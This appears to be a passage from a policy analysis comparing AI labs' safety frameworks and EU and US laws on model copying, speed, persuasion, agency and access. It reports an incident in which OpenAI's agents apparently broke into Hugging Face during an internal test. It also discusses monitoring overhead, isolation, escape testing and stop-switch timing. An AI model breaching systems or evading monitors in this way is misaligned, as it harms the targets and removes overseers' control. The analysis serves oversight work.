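Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to combining capability with circumstances. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, has a table of thresholds under the heading "Capability or usage threshold":

| Threshold | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | The AI can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
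| Novel chemical or biological weapons | The AI can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on the AI, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate capacity for autonomy and subterfuge |
| Automated research | The AI can replace or dramatically speed up large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons, energy or AI |

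Unlike the other thresholds, the third is one a model can cross without becoming more capable. The same model may qualify if a company gives it access to the company's most sensitive systems and starts to depend on it. The threshold combines capability, access and goal-directed action, which resembles the three pillars that Bengio and colleagues proposed. It requires only "moderate" ability, which would be strange if intelligence were the main source of danger.

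The fourth threshold depends partly on how much it costs Anthropic to run copies of a model. Anthropic currently applies the threshold only to AI research, and would consider it met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. If the copies needed cost eight times as much as the staff, halving the price of computation would reduce that to four times, and the model would cross the threshold with the same abilities.

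The other way to cross the threshold is for Anthropic to observe or expect AI capabilities advancing at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research. In its example, computation and efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain. Twice the rate would fit two such years into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). This measures the field's rate of progress rather than the speed at which any instance thinks or acts.

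The table has no threshold for persuasion, although evidence that a model doesn't tend to manipulate users can form part of the case that it is safe. It has none for hacking either, which is surprising because Anthropic developed the first model to finish AISI's 32-step attack. The first version of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, but in October 2024 the company reduced this to a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing. It had decided that replication at the level it first considered did not justify stronger safeguards. OpenAI made a similar choice when it put replication among its Research Categories. Both companies now give less weight to a model's ability to copy itself than to its ability to do AI research.

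The number of copies in use does trigger a duty to report. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and the report must cover any internal model that it uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", though the policy doesn't give a figure for "large-scale". General ability also triggers a duty to report, since Anthropic must publish a new analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

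Crossing a threshold in Anthropic's policy now has weaker consequences than before. GovAI explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Version 3 separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations if other companies don't. It promises to delay development only under certain conditions, such as when it has a significant lead in building a highly capable model.

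### Laws that begin with computation

The EU AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including testing the models, reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents. The EU presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, but the developer can try to rebut the presumption.

The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below this line. Annex XIII of the Act gives the criteria:

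- the number of parameters, the training data and the training computation;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images;
- results on benchmarks, with attention to autonomy, scalability, ability to learn new tasks, and access to tools;
- reach in the European market, which the Commission presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end-users.

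The Annex therefore includes agency and access. Its last two criteria concern scale, but they are based on the number of customers rather than the number of instances, and one business user might run a single chatbot or several thousand agents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran mostly on an internal research model, which would have scored zero for reach because it had no customers.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Uuk and colleagues note that loss of control is one of four systemic risks the Code requires developers to assess. The others are weapons of mass destruction, cyber attack and harmful manipulation. OpenAI has signed the Code, so it has agreed to assess manipulation in Europe even though its own Preparedness Framework no longer tracks persuasion. In May 2026 it published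 a separate document on how its practices fit the Code and California's law (OpenAI, 2026), but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

The Code has the widest list of properties. The capabilities it lists include persuasion, long-term planning, self-replication and the use of tools. The propensities include seeking power and colluding with other AI systems. The affordances include access to computing power that would let a model work faster, and the possibility of running it in parallel. Developers have to consider these sources of risk, but the Code doesn't set a number of copies or actions per second that would trigger a safeguard.

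California's frontier law, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in certain ways, including through expert-level help with weapons, a cyber attack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses similar triggers after amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

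The revenue test mainly exempts small companies. It also loosely tracks how many copies of a model a developer can afford to run, which the computation test does not.

#### Why computation serves as the entry test

A regulator who wants to act before a dangerous model exists can't test its abilities. But the developer must reserve chips and electricity months ahead, and can estimate the training computation from the planned number of parameters and amount of text. At six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the developer knows before training begins that the model will exceed the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

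Ren and colleagues found that computation also tracks general ability very closely among base models. A computation threshold is in effect a forecast based on general intelligence, even though the laws hardly use the word.

The forecast becomes less useful as the field advances. Davidson estimates that GPT-4 took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which would put the best model of early 2023 already above the European threshold. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, which is 50 times the European threshold and five times California's. The thresholds still separate large developers from small ones, but they are little help in identifying which of the leading models is most dangerous. They also miss improvements that need little extra training, such as the reward model that made a small Llama model much more persuasive.

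Training computation can even point the wrong way on copying. Compare the model above with one that has 20 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens:

| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 200 billion | 20 billion |
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens | 40 trillion tokens |
| Training computation | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Above the European line? | Yes | No |
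| Copies on the same machines | 1,000 | About 10,000 |

The smaller model has a tenth of the parameters, so it costs roughly a tenth as much to run. Its owner can run ten times as many copies for the same money, yet the presumption of systemic risk doesn't apply to it. The larger model may well be more dangerous, but we can't use the threshold to work out when the extra copies would make up for the difference in ability.

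Training computation also excludes the computation used later to run a model. In AISI's tests, a larger token budget let the same model complete much longer hacking tasks. A law that counted the computation used to run models would come closer to measuring how many copies are running and how fast. But it would be much harder to apply, because usage changes every hour and a company may spread it over several countries. The total would also not distinguish a million people asking for recipes from a thousand agents trying to break into a bank.

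### Comparing the documents

In this table, "trigger" means that the property helps determine whether a safeguard or legal duty applies. "Considered" means that developers or officials must or may take the property into account, but there is no fixed threshold. The rows for laws cover only their rules on frontier or general-purpose models.

| Document | Copying | Speed | Persuasion | Agency | Access |
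|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Considered | No | No | Trigger | Considered |
| Google DeepMind | Considered | No | Trigger | Considered | Considered |
| Anthropic | Trigger, for reporting | No | Considered | Trigger | Trigger |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Considered | No | No | Considered | Considered |
| EU Code of Practice | Considered | Considered | Considered | Considered | Considered |
| California and New York | No | No | No | Considered | No |

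Some of these entries count a property generously. For example, OpenAI gets a "trigger" for agency because a model counts as Critical only if it can attack without step-by-step guidance, so agency matters only as part of hacking ability. Even with this generous counting, speed is absent almost everywhere, as it was from the academic schemes. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) warned of attacks "at unprecedented speed and scale", but no company has a threshold for either.

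### Limits on number and rate

None of these documents limits how many instances a developer may run or how many actions those instances may take per minute. Developers restrict how many requests each customer can make, but those are ordinary commercial limits that don't apply to a developer's own experiments.

A simple cap on the number of instances would be a crude rule, because a popular chatbot may run a very large number at once, most of them harmlessly answering one person each. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack also needed large teams of agents to read the records. Instances are more worrying when they can communicate, use the same credentials and act without a person's approval. A company could require a new safety review each time the number of such instances rose tenfold, much as Google requires new tests when a model improves.

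Another gap is that Google requires its safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, and OpenAI's framework has a similar rule. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. California's law helps by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use, but it lets them decide how.

The attack changed OpenAI's practice more than its categories. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, reports that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the protections are sufficient for a model's "capabilities and access". It therefore considers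 access explicitly alongside capability when making this decision, whereas access is only an assumption in the cybersecurity rating.

OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to escape, reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. Isolation removes some of the danger of having many agents. Agents that can't communicate can still make many separate attempts at a break-in, but one that succeeds can't tell the others how it did so or ask them to help with the next step.

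Monitoring becomes more expensive as the number of copies grows, because something has to check what each one does. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. A developer under pressure to save money could check a smaller share of the work as it runs more agents.

OpenAI deals with speed by stopping models quickly rather than by limiting how fast they act. It can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Thirty-five seconds is short compared with the July attack, which lasted days, but the Slammer worm, which doubled every 8.5 seconds, could have grown about 17-fold in that time. The delay before anyone gives the order may matter more. In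 June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the test, so a faster switch would not have helped.

Google's framework dates from April 2026 and Anthropic's from 8 July, the day OpenAI's agents opened their main message board, so neither version could take account of the attack. OpenAI's new measures are more specific, but they describe one company's current practices, and OpenAI could relax them without crossing any threshold in its framework.
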